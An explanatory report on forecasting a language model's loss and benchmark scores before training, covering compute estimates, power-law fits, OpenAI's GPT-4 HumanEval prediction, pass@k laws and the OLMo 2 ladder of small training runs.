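# Forecasting a language model's task performance before it is trained

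## What a performance forecast predicts and what it starts from

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Training is the long automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers in the program until it predicts text well. A performance forecast estimates, before that training begins, how the finished model will score on a particular test. The forecaster usually trains some much smaller models (the small runs) in a similar way, measures how their results improve with scale, and extends the trend to the planned model (the target model).

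Developers forecast performance because training is expensive. They can typically afford to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), so they have to settle its design beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise explains that the company worked on prediction because extensive tuning of the full-size model was not feasible.

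### Pretraining, parameters and compute

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

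Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, a model with N parameters makes a prediction using about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N operations. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about another 4N, so the total is about 6N operations per token.

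Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives a training compute of about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is within about 2% of the actual budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, which Hoffmann and colleagues chose to match that of an earlier model, Gopher. The estimate depends on which parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the Kaplan team left out the embedding parameters, which handle vocabulary and word position, while the Chinchilla team counted all parameters. The difference is minor for a large model, but embeddings can be a large share of the total in the tiny models that forecasters fit their curves to.

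Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer's next large model will often use more compute than any it has trained before, so any forecast of its performance has to be an extrapolation.

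Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and the training software reinforces the ones that score well. In 2023, forecasters could nearly ignore post-training when predicting exam results, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after it. Ignoring post-training is much less safe for a model that goes through long reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, since the forecast then misses whatever that training adds.

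### The loss and the law it follows

Developers track pretraining by measuring the model's loss on a test text. Each token in the text has a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it as the next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.61 for a probability of one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

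Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a power law as compute grows, with some of their trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law means that each multiplication of compute by ten multiplies the loss by the same factor, in their case roughly 0.89. Such a curve would eventually reach zero, which is impossible for real text because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The Kaplan team accepted that the trend had to flatten somewhere. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant for the floor, and OpenAI later used that form for GPT-4:

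L(C) = aC^b + c, with b negative.

Here c is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The other term, aC^b, is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. The developer knows none of the three constants in advance and has to fit them to the small runs. Henighan and colleagues could estimate c for images but not for language, because the losses of even the largest language models of 2020 were too far above it to give a meaningful value.

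For example, a developer might train three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and extrapolate from their losses to predict the loss of a target model with 100 times the compute of the largest.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 0.80 |
| 10^21 | 2.44 | 0.64 |
| 10^23 (target) | 2.21 (forecast) | 0.41 (forecast) |

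The developer measures only the first three losses. They fall by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so each tenfold increase in compute brings four fifths of the previous gain. Gains that shrink at this rate add up to a finite total: starting from 2.80, the loss can fall by 0.20 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.00 and no further. That puts the floor c at 1.80, and subtracting it gives the last column. Two more tenfold steps multiply the reducible part by 0.8 twice, from 0.64 to 0.41, and adding the floor back gives 2.21. (In the notation of the law, b is about −0.097 and a about 69.)

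If the third run had come out at 2.45 instead of 2.44, the gains would be 0.20 and 0.15, the ratio 0.75, the floor 2.00 and the forecast 2.25. A change of 0.01 in one small run would thus raise the forecast by 0.04 and the estimated floor by 0.20. Real forecasters use more runs than this, partly for that reason. They also have to assume that the curve keeps its shape at scales they haven't tested, which no number of small runs can prove.

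### Why benchmark scores are harder

Most people outside a laboratory care more about what a model can do than about its loss. The usual measure of this is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on HumanEval, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 70.0% and 48.1%. The testers showed the models five example questions before each MMLU question and none before each HumanEval problem. Prompting choices like these affect the score, so a forecast has to specify the testing conditions as well as the benchmark.

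The loss is smooth because it averages a graded penalty over a very large number of tokens (Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million as a test set), so a small gain in probability on any token lowers the average a little. A benchmark has far fewer items, and each is often scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a question a probability of 15% and a wrong option 40%. A better model might raise the correct option to 30% while the wrong one stays at 40%, and it would still score zero on that question. A slight further improvement could then make the correct option more probable than the wrong one and earn the full mark. The benchmark score also has a floor at the level of guessing (25% with four options) and a ceiling at 100%, so its curve has to bend at both ends even when the loss falls steadily.

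Loss tends to be a less noisy measure than task accuracy. OpenAI gave low noise as its reason for forecasting GPT-4's loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, especially for small models. This makes forecasting harder because small models supply most of the data. Bits per byte, a loss-like measure that takes account of text length, generally gave smoother trends on the same tasks.

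In the extreme case, called emergence, a score stays at chance over a range of scales and then rises. If all the small runs score at chance, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. Researchers disagree about how much of the jump comes from the model and how much from the scoring rule.

A two-step forecast predicts a loss, or a similarly smooth quantity, from training compute and then converts that prediction into a benchmark score. This was still the usual approach when *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argued for fitting the score directly to training compute. The two-step approach relies on models with equal loss having about equal scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that this tends to hold but call the relationship far from absolute. The amount of accuracy lost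 in the conversion differs from task to task and has to be measured.

### Four kinds of forecast

Researchers use the word "forecast" for at least four different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

From here on, this report covers forecasts of a planned model's absolute score, such as a prediction that a model with a given design and a budget of 10^25 FLOP will get 72% on a named benchmark. The forecaster commits to a number before seeing any results from the run, and anyone can later check the error.

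A developer choosing between two training recipes only needs the forecasts to rank them correctly. If the forecasts are 60% and 65% and the finished models score 70% and 74%, both forecasts are 9 or 10 points too low, but the developer still picks the better recipe. Much of the research on small proxy models is about ranking, often of candidate pretraining datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also aims to rank models on a task without fitting a curve for the absolute score. Its reason is that most scaling methods need either a family of models at several sizes or a large population of models that score above chance, and someone evaluating a new architecture may have neither.

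Predicting the rest of a run already under way is a different task, because the forecast can use data from the run itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of the training curve from each of 682 real runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and the best conventional curve fitter scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. No method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail. These results matter to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but by then the run has used a fifth of its budget.

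Finally, some forecasters predict the best score that any model will reach by a given date. That score depends on how performance changes with scale, how much compute companies will buy, and which new techniques they will find. A forecaster can make such a prediction without knowing anything about a particular training run, by extending a trend in published scores or in an aggregate such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The prediction can be wrong because a company delays a release, even if the scaling law is accurate.

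The last three kinds come in below as evidence, where a result about rankings, partial runs or dates bears on the absolute score.

### Who uses these forecasts

Developers use performance forecasts to decide how to divide up compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest included scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate that final runs took about 23% and 12%, with wide margins of error. The small runs used to make a forecast are therefore part of an exploratory budget that is larger than the cost of the final training run.

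Safety teams want advance warning of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts these capabilities into tiers. In its top tier for cyber offense, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company tests for signs of a new tier before deployment, using score levels that it sets in advance, but by then the model already exists. With a forecast of the same scores, security staff could know what to prepare for before training starts. Forecasts are also useful partway through training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documentation would seem to need some estimate of what further training will add.

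Snell, Wallace and colleagues argued in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that forecasts give policymakers time to prepare; they also mention investors. Some laws already rely on a crude forecast when they single out models above a threshold of training compute, using compute as a proxy for capability. Compute is an imperfect proxy because the constants in the loss law apply to only one training recipe, and a better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a personal post by Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone but is unsure that it is exactly the right one for pacing development.

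OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's programming score is a good first case because the company registered it before training ended. In the general procedure, the developer plans a set of small runs, known as a ladder, uses them to predict the target model's loss, and then converts that loss into a score. A forecaster who cannot pay for a ladder can fit a curve to models that others have released. Tasks on which every small model scores at chance need separate methods. For other tasks, the forecaster has to check that scores rise steadily with scale. The forecaster then corrects for differences between the final recipe and the small runs, including reinforcement learning after pretraining. Trials on past models show how large the errors are after allowing for noise in the benchmark. A developer needs to know those errors to judge whether the methods carry over to agentic tasks, in which a model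 works through many steps with tools, and whether a forecast is precise enough to justify starting or continuing a run.

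## Predicting the share of coding problems solved, as OpenAI did for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on computer code and its success at writing short programs. For the loss forecast, OpenAI measured loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It fitted the power law with a floor to small runs that used the same training methods as GPT-4 and at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It made this forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results.

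The programming forecast came from runs with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered it before training finished, using only information available before training began. Both forecasts were therefore real extrapolations, although OpenAI does not claim to have registered either one before it committed to the run. Outsiders learned of them in March 2023, when OpenAI published the predictions and results together, seven months after GPT-4 finished training. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI called the model its first large one whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time, and added that it was only starting to develop methods for measures other than loss.

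The programming problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. An answer is correct only if the finished code passes every test. The pass rate for a problem is the share of correct answers among many samples. A small model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would usually fail on a single try, so the pass rate can show ability that a single-try score misses.

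### The pass-rate law

For a set of problems P, OpenAI found that this relationship approximately held:

−E_P[log pass_rate(C)] = αC^(−k)

To get the left side, take the log of the model's pass rate on each problem, reverse the sign, and average over the set. This is the same penalty as in the loss, but for whole programs instead of single tokens. The right side is a power law in training compute C, with two positive constants to fit. (This k is an exponent and has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.)

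Here is an invented example with two small runs, which sets the target model's compute to 1.

| Training compute | Mean −log pass rate | Geometric-mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 10^−3 | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| 1 (target) | 0.71 (forecast) | 49% (forecast) |

A hundredfold increase in compute halves the value in the middle column, so 100^k = 2 and k ≈ 0.15. The target model uses 1000 times as much compute as the second run, so its predicted value is 2.0 divided by 1000^0.15 (about 2.8), or 0.71. This is also the value of α, because C is 1 at the target. If the second run's value had been 2.1 instead of 2.0, the forecast pass rate would have been 45% instead of 49%.

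The last column is the geometric mean of the pass rates, found by averaging their logs and then undoing the log. It is lower than the ordinary average whenever the problems differ in difficulty. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. The same geometric mean can also correspond to different ordinary averages. A geometric mean of 49% could come from a model that passes every problem 49% of the time, or from one that always passes half of them and passes the rest 24% of the time, which has an ordinary average of 62%. A developer who wants to predict the ordinary average therefore also has to forecast how pass rates vary across problems.

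The log is worth this trouble because it shows progress on problems that a small model almost always fails. Suppose a model's pass rate on one of 23 problems rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the other rates stay the same. The ordinary average pass rate rises by 0.004 percentage points, which no practical test could detect, while the mean −log pass rate falls by 0.10.

### Dropped problems and difficulty buckets

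Because the log of zero is minus infinity, a single problem that a small model never solves makes the whole average infinite. More sampling helps only up to a point, since a model with a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once within some large number of samples. It hypothesized that the law also holds for the other problems but could not check this.

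OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the benchmark, and sorted the other 149 into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. Sorting by difficulty helps because performance on easy and hard problems improves at different stages, so one curve through all of them may fit none of them well. Performance on an individual problem can also occasionally get worse with scale, and averaging over a bucket smooths this out.

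The published chart shows the third-easiest bucket, which has 23 problems. OpenAI describes its prediction for that bucket as very accurate and its predictions for the other five as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. It may have happened because the law has no floor, which implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. The forecast for easy problems is already close to that limit, and a few ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests could keep the real pass rate below it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* accounts for such flaws with a variant of its own law that has a ceiling below 100%.

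### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. For the forecasts, it plotted the small runs but did not list their sizes or say how many answers it sampled per problem. It also gave no fitted constants or numerical forecast errors, and it showed no charts for the other five buckets.

Readers therefore have to judge the accuracy by eye, from a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 5. A miss of 0.1 would move the GPT-4 marker by 2% of the chart's height, which is easy to overlook. If the pass rate were near 49%, as in the example above, the same miss would equal about 5 percentage points.

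GPT-4's final HumanEval score of 67.0% can't be used to check OpenAI's forecast, because the score covers all 164 problems and OpenAI published no forecast for the full set. OpenAI also found that about 25% of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's pretraining data. This had little effect on the final score (GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the remaining problems), but OpenAI does not say whether the buckets included the overlapping problems.

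The GPT-4 case shows that a developer can closely predict a pass rate by extrapolating across a factor of 1,000 in compute, at least for coding problems that its small models sometimes solve. The case covers only one target model and one benchmark, so other developers can't infer from it how large an error to expect. OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed the downward trend of earlier models.

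### Measuring very low pass rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to reproduce this kind of forecast with an open method. To deal with the problem of zeros, their technique, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until r of them have passed, and estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples drawn. If r is 2 and the second success comes on the 4,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.05%. At that rate, a fixed test of 100 samples would have a 95% chance of finding no success. Hu and colleagues stopped at 10,000 samples per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks, so some estimates were still zero.

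They also gave a reason to expect a law of OpenAI's form. The probability of producing a particular correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the negative log of that probability is the sum of the token losses. If each token's loss falls as a power of model size N, with the same exponent and no floor, the sum does too, and the pass rate is about exp(−cN^(−α)). This is a straight line on a plot of log(−log pass rate) against log N. The derivation assumes that one way of writing the answer accounts for most of the pass rate, which is doubtful for programs, so it is better read as a motivation for the formula than as a proof.

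Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one series on code and the other on code and general text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models and predicted the performance of the seventh. Besides HumanEval, they tested the models on questions about dates and on guessing a film from emojis. They made predictions both with a single curve for the whole benchmark and with a separate curve for each problem.

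| Task (training data) | Actual pass rate | One curve for all problems | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date questions (code and text) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji films (code and text) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the relative error in the first row with separate curves. The other seven relative errors range from about 2% to 21%. Separate curves did better in three of the four rows and worse on the emoji films. They can help because pass rates on different problems can grow at very different rates. Between the smallest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the pass rate on an easy HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On a hard one, it was zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. For hard problems with too few successes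 to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on a reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using a relationship fitted on easier problems.

These extrapolations were much shorter than OpenAI's. The largest of the small runs had 1.5 billion parameters and 30.8 billion training tokens, while the target model had 2.45 billion parameters and 49 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 times the compute. The experiment shows that very low pass rates can follow a usable trend, but it doesn't test whether the trend holds over a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

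PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options already passes 25% of the time and the noise hides any small improvement. Lucky guesses can also distort results on open-ended tasks. Hu and colleagues had to remove some film titles that were common words, because models of every size produced them by accident.

On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns from a few examples, pass rates increasingly outpaced the law's straight line, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They prove that multi-step reasoning alone would instead slow improvement relative to the law, because if each step obeys the law at its own speed, the slowest step eventually limits performance on the whole task. Acceleration could occur if a model contains several mechanisms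 for a task and a fast-improving one overtakes the others. That explanation fitted the curves after the fact, but Hu and colleagues did not use it to predict a larger model's performance, and they call their own test of it superficial.

### Forecasting pass@k

When a model's pass rate is tiny, a forecaster can give it more attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 63% if the attempts are independent, so a weak model can score well above zero.

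Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how the choice of k affects a forecast. They used Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Their law is close to OpenAI's:

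−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

Schaeffer and colleagues instead average pass@k over the problems before taking the log, so a single unsolved problem no longer makes the result infinite. They also add a floor, E₀, and let all three constants depend on k.

On GSM8K, the fitted floor fell from about 2 at the smallest k to about zero at k = 100, and the exponent α rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as k went up to 10,000, so more attempts gave a steeper curve without a plateau. MATH, the harder benchmark, still had a floor of 0.45 at k = 10,000. The floor at small k describes how Pythia models improved over the range that Schaeffer and colleagues measured, and models trained with a different recipe can score far higher. Taken literally, a floor of 2 on GSM8K would cap the pass rate at about 14% regardless of compute, yet GPT-4 scored 92%, helped somewhat by having part of the benchmark's training set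 in its data.

They then ran a backtest, predicting the GSM8K performance of the Pythia model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. For k = 1 and k = 100, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and the relative error leveled off at about 10%. For k = 10,000, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30, and the relative error was larger. Raising k therefore simplifies the curve but does not make the forecast more accurate.

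These relative errors apply to −log(pass@k), not to the score itself. If the true score is 10%, a 10% error in the log gives a forecast of about 8% or 13%. If the true score is 95%, even a 50% error in the log can give a forecast of about 93%. Scores rise with k, so a large relative error at high k may be a small error in percentage points. But if users will accept only the first answer, the relevant score is pass@1, not pass@10,000.

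Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting pass@k from parameters and tokens as separate inputs, and from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The three laws had similar errors on the target. On GSM8K, the constants of the reference-solution law stabilized much earlier, using models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were not clearly better. To use this law, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the target will assign to the reference solutions, because the target doesn't exist yet.

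Schaeffer and colleagues' backtest seems less encouraging than OpenAI's successful prediction across a factor of 1,000 in compute. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they used a public model family, including partly trained checkpoints, while OpenAI trained small models for the purpose and sorted problems by difficulty. They suggest that the sorting may have helped and leave testing this to later work.

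*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, uses its own small training runs and also fits a power law to the log of the average score, but without a floor. On HumanEval with one attempt, its forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest of those runs were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, a relative error of 5.1%. A formula that combines compute with the number of attempts, k, was fitted to smaller models with up to 32 attempts and was off by 2.8 points on held-out data. The paper includes the scores used for the fit, which OpenAI did not publish.

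The standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k answers per problem, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so anyone with fewer has to extrapolate in k as well as in compute. The extrapolation can be badly wrong. If a model fails a problem 64 times out of 64, its true pass rate could be zero, or it could be 1%, which would produce 64 straight failures about half the time. Its pass@1,000 would be zero in the first case and almost 100% in the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) recommends reporting the range of values consistent with the samples, and treating any single extrapolated number as conditional on the chosen formula. Only more samples per problem can narrow this kind of ambiguity, though testing more problems makes the estimates more precise.

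### Later registered forecasts

In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has since registered a prediction for loss. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one of its small runs, reports this forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Marin has released the small models, the recipe and the data behind its charts, so outsiders can redo the fit.

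*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes another such forecast. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, which is a better result than predicted but still a forecasting error.

Marin also forecast scores on HumanEval, MMLU and GSM8K, but it describes only the loss forecast as pre-registered. It found that below about 10^21 FLOP, scores stayed near chance while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Unlike OpenAI, it made a two-step forecast from those probabilities, as Meta had done for its Llama 3 models, instead of sampling thousands of answers to find the rare successes.

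## Training a set of small models and predicting the large model's loss

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a ladder of small training runs to make a two-step forecast for OLMo 2, an open family of language models. The two target models are a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

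### The OLMo 2 ladder

The ladder has four model sizes: 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Bhagia and colleagues trained each size four times, with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla work found that a ratio of roughly 20 is compute-optimal, meaning it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
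|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest run | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 20 | 4.3 × 10^18 |
| Largest run | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 200 | 2.0 × 10^21 |
| All 16 runs | | | | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| 7B target | 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 570 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 13B target | 13.2 billion | 5 trillion | 380 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The whole ladder of small models used 3.2% as much compute as the 7B target and 1.3% as much as the 13B target. Doubling a model's size at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters quadruples the compute, so the four runs at the largest size used about two thirds of the ladder's total. The forecast still has to extrapolate to 80 to 200 times the compute of the largest small run. For a developer with a fixed compute budget, Bhagia and colleagues recommend making the small models larger rather than training them longer, because adding larger sizes reduced their prediction errors more.

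The small runs have to resemble the target model in everything except scale. These runs used the same data mixture and basic architecture as the targets, though some proportions inside the network differed. They also followed the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. For OLMo 2, the learning rate rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. Each small run went through this whole schedule, compressed to its own length.

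A developer can't treat the halfway point of a long run as a finished short run, because the learning rate is still high at that point and lowering it reduces the loss substantially. The 7B target model stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens on a schedule planned for 5 trillion, so the OLMo team trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to 10%.

### Why compute alone is not enough

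Two models can use the same compute and end with different losses. A model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training tokens would need the same compute, but a later fit to the Chinchilla data (given below) predicts a loss of 2.03 for it, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. By the same fit, a compute-optimal model could reach 2.03 with about a sixth of the compute. Developers still train small models on very large numbers of tokens because small models are cheaper to run once trained.

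Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, wrote the loss as a function of compute and the token ratio M = D/N:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) C^(−η)

When M is fixed, the bracket is a constant and the formula becomes the first section's power law with a floor. Changing M shifts the curve without changing its exponent. A developer can therefore train every small model at the target model's ratio M and fit loss as a function of compute alone, or vary the ratio and use a formula that includes it.

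Gadre and colleagues used the second approach. They fitted the formula to five small runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320. They then used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. This comparison excludes the compute used in an earlier search over 435 small models for good settings.

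### Setting the learning rate and batch size

The best training settings change with model size, so training every small model with the large model's settings would make some of them perform worse than they could. The important settings are the peak learning rate, the warm-up length and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between updates.

Badly tuned small runs distort the fitted law. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues studied why the Kaplan and Chinchilla teams disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute. When they reproduced Kaplan's approach on one dataset, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.835. After they counted the compute of the last layer, shortened the warm-up for small models and tuned the learning rate and batch size, the exponent fell to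 0.497, close to Chinchilla's. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be about 320 times larger under the first exponent and about 31 times larger under the second.

Better warm-up and tuning lowered the small models' loss a lot but the larger models' loss only slightly, so the smallest models in an untuned ladder have the largest errors. In the invented example from the first section, adding 0.05 to the smallest run's loss would raise the forecast from 2.21 to 2.27, because the curve would seem to flatten sooner.

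Bhagia and colleagues used Porian's method to scale down the 7B target's settings. The peak learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of model size, falling from 9.7 × 10^−4 for the smallest model to 5.2 × 10^−4 for the 1.3B model and 3.0 × 10^−4 for the 7B target. Batches grow from about 0.5 million to 1.6 million tokens, and the warm-up lasts for about as many tokens as the model has parameters. The 13B target's peak learning rate of 9.0 × 10^−4 doesn't fit this pattern.

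Another option is to change the network so that the best settings stay the same as it gets wider. In a wider network, each output adds up the contributions of more parameters, so the same learning rate changes the output more. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, compensates by scaling each layer's initial values and learning rate with its width. With the common optimizer Adam, for example, the learning rate of the hidden layers is inversely proportional to width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

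The theory behind μP covers width, and other dimensions need their own corrections. The best peak learning rate is still smaller for longer runs, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as depth rose from 8 to 24 without a depth correction, but stayed almost constant with one. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a law for the best learning rate to models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters. Under this law, doubling the training tokens lowers the best rate by 22%, and doubling the model size lowers it by 14%. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters scored higher on MMLU with the rate from this law than with settings transferred by μP.

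### Fitting loss to model size and data

Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula that the Chinchilla team had introduced:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. They applied it to task loss, measured only on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. For MMLU, the fit was

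L(N, D) = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45.

For the 7B target, this gives about 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75 bits per byte. Doubling the model size would lower the loss by 0.03, and doubling the data would lower it by 0.015. The larger gain from model size is expected for a model trained far past the compute-optimal ratio.

Researchers usually find the five constants by numerical search. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants to minimize the Huber loss between the logs of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a single bad run can't dominate the fit. Since the search can get stuck in a poor solution, the program repeats it from thousands of starting points and keeps the best result.

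The table gives the relative errors of the ladder's task-loss predictions, along with those of a simpler law that uses only compute.

| Task | 7B, size and data | 7B, compute only | 13B, size and data | 13B, compute only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
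| Social IQa | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 2.4% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 12.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 5.3% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Average | 5.2% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% |

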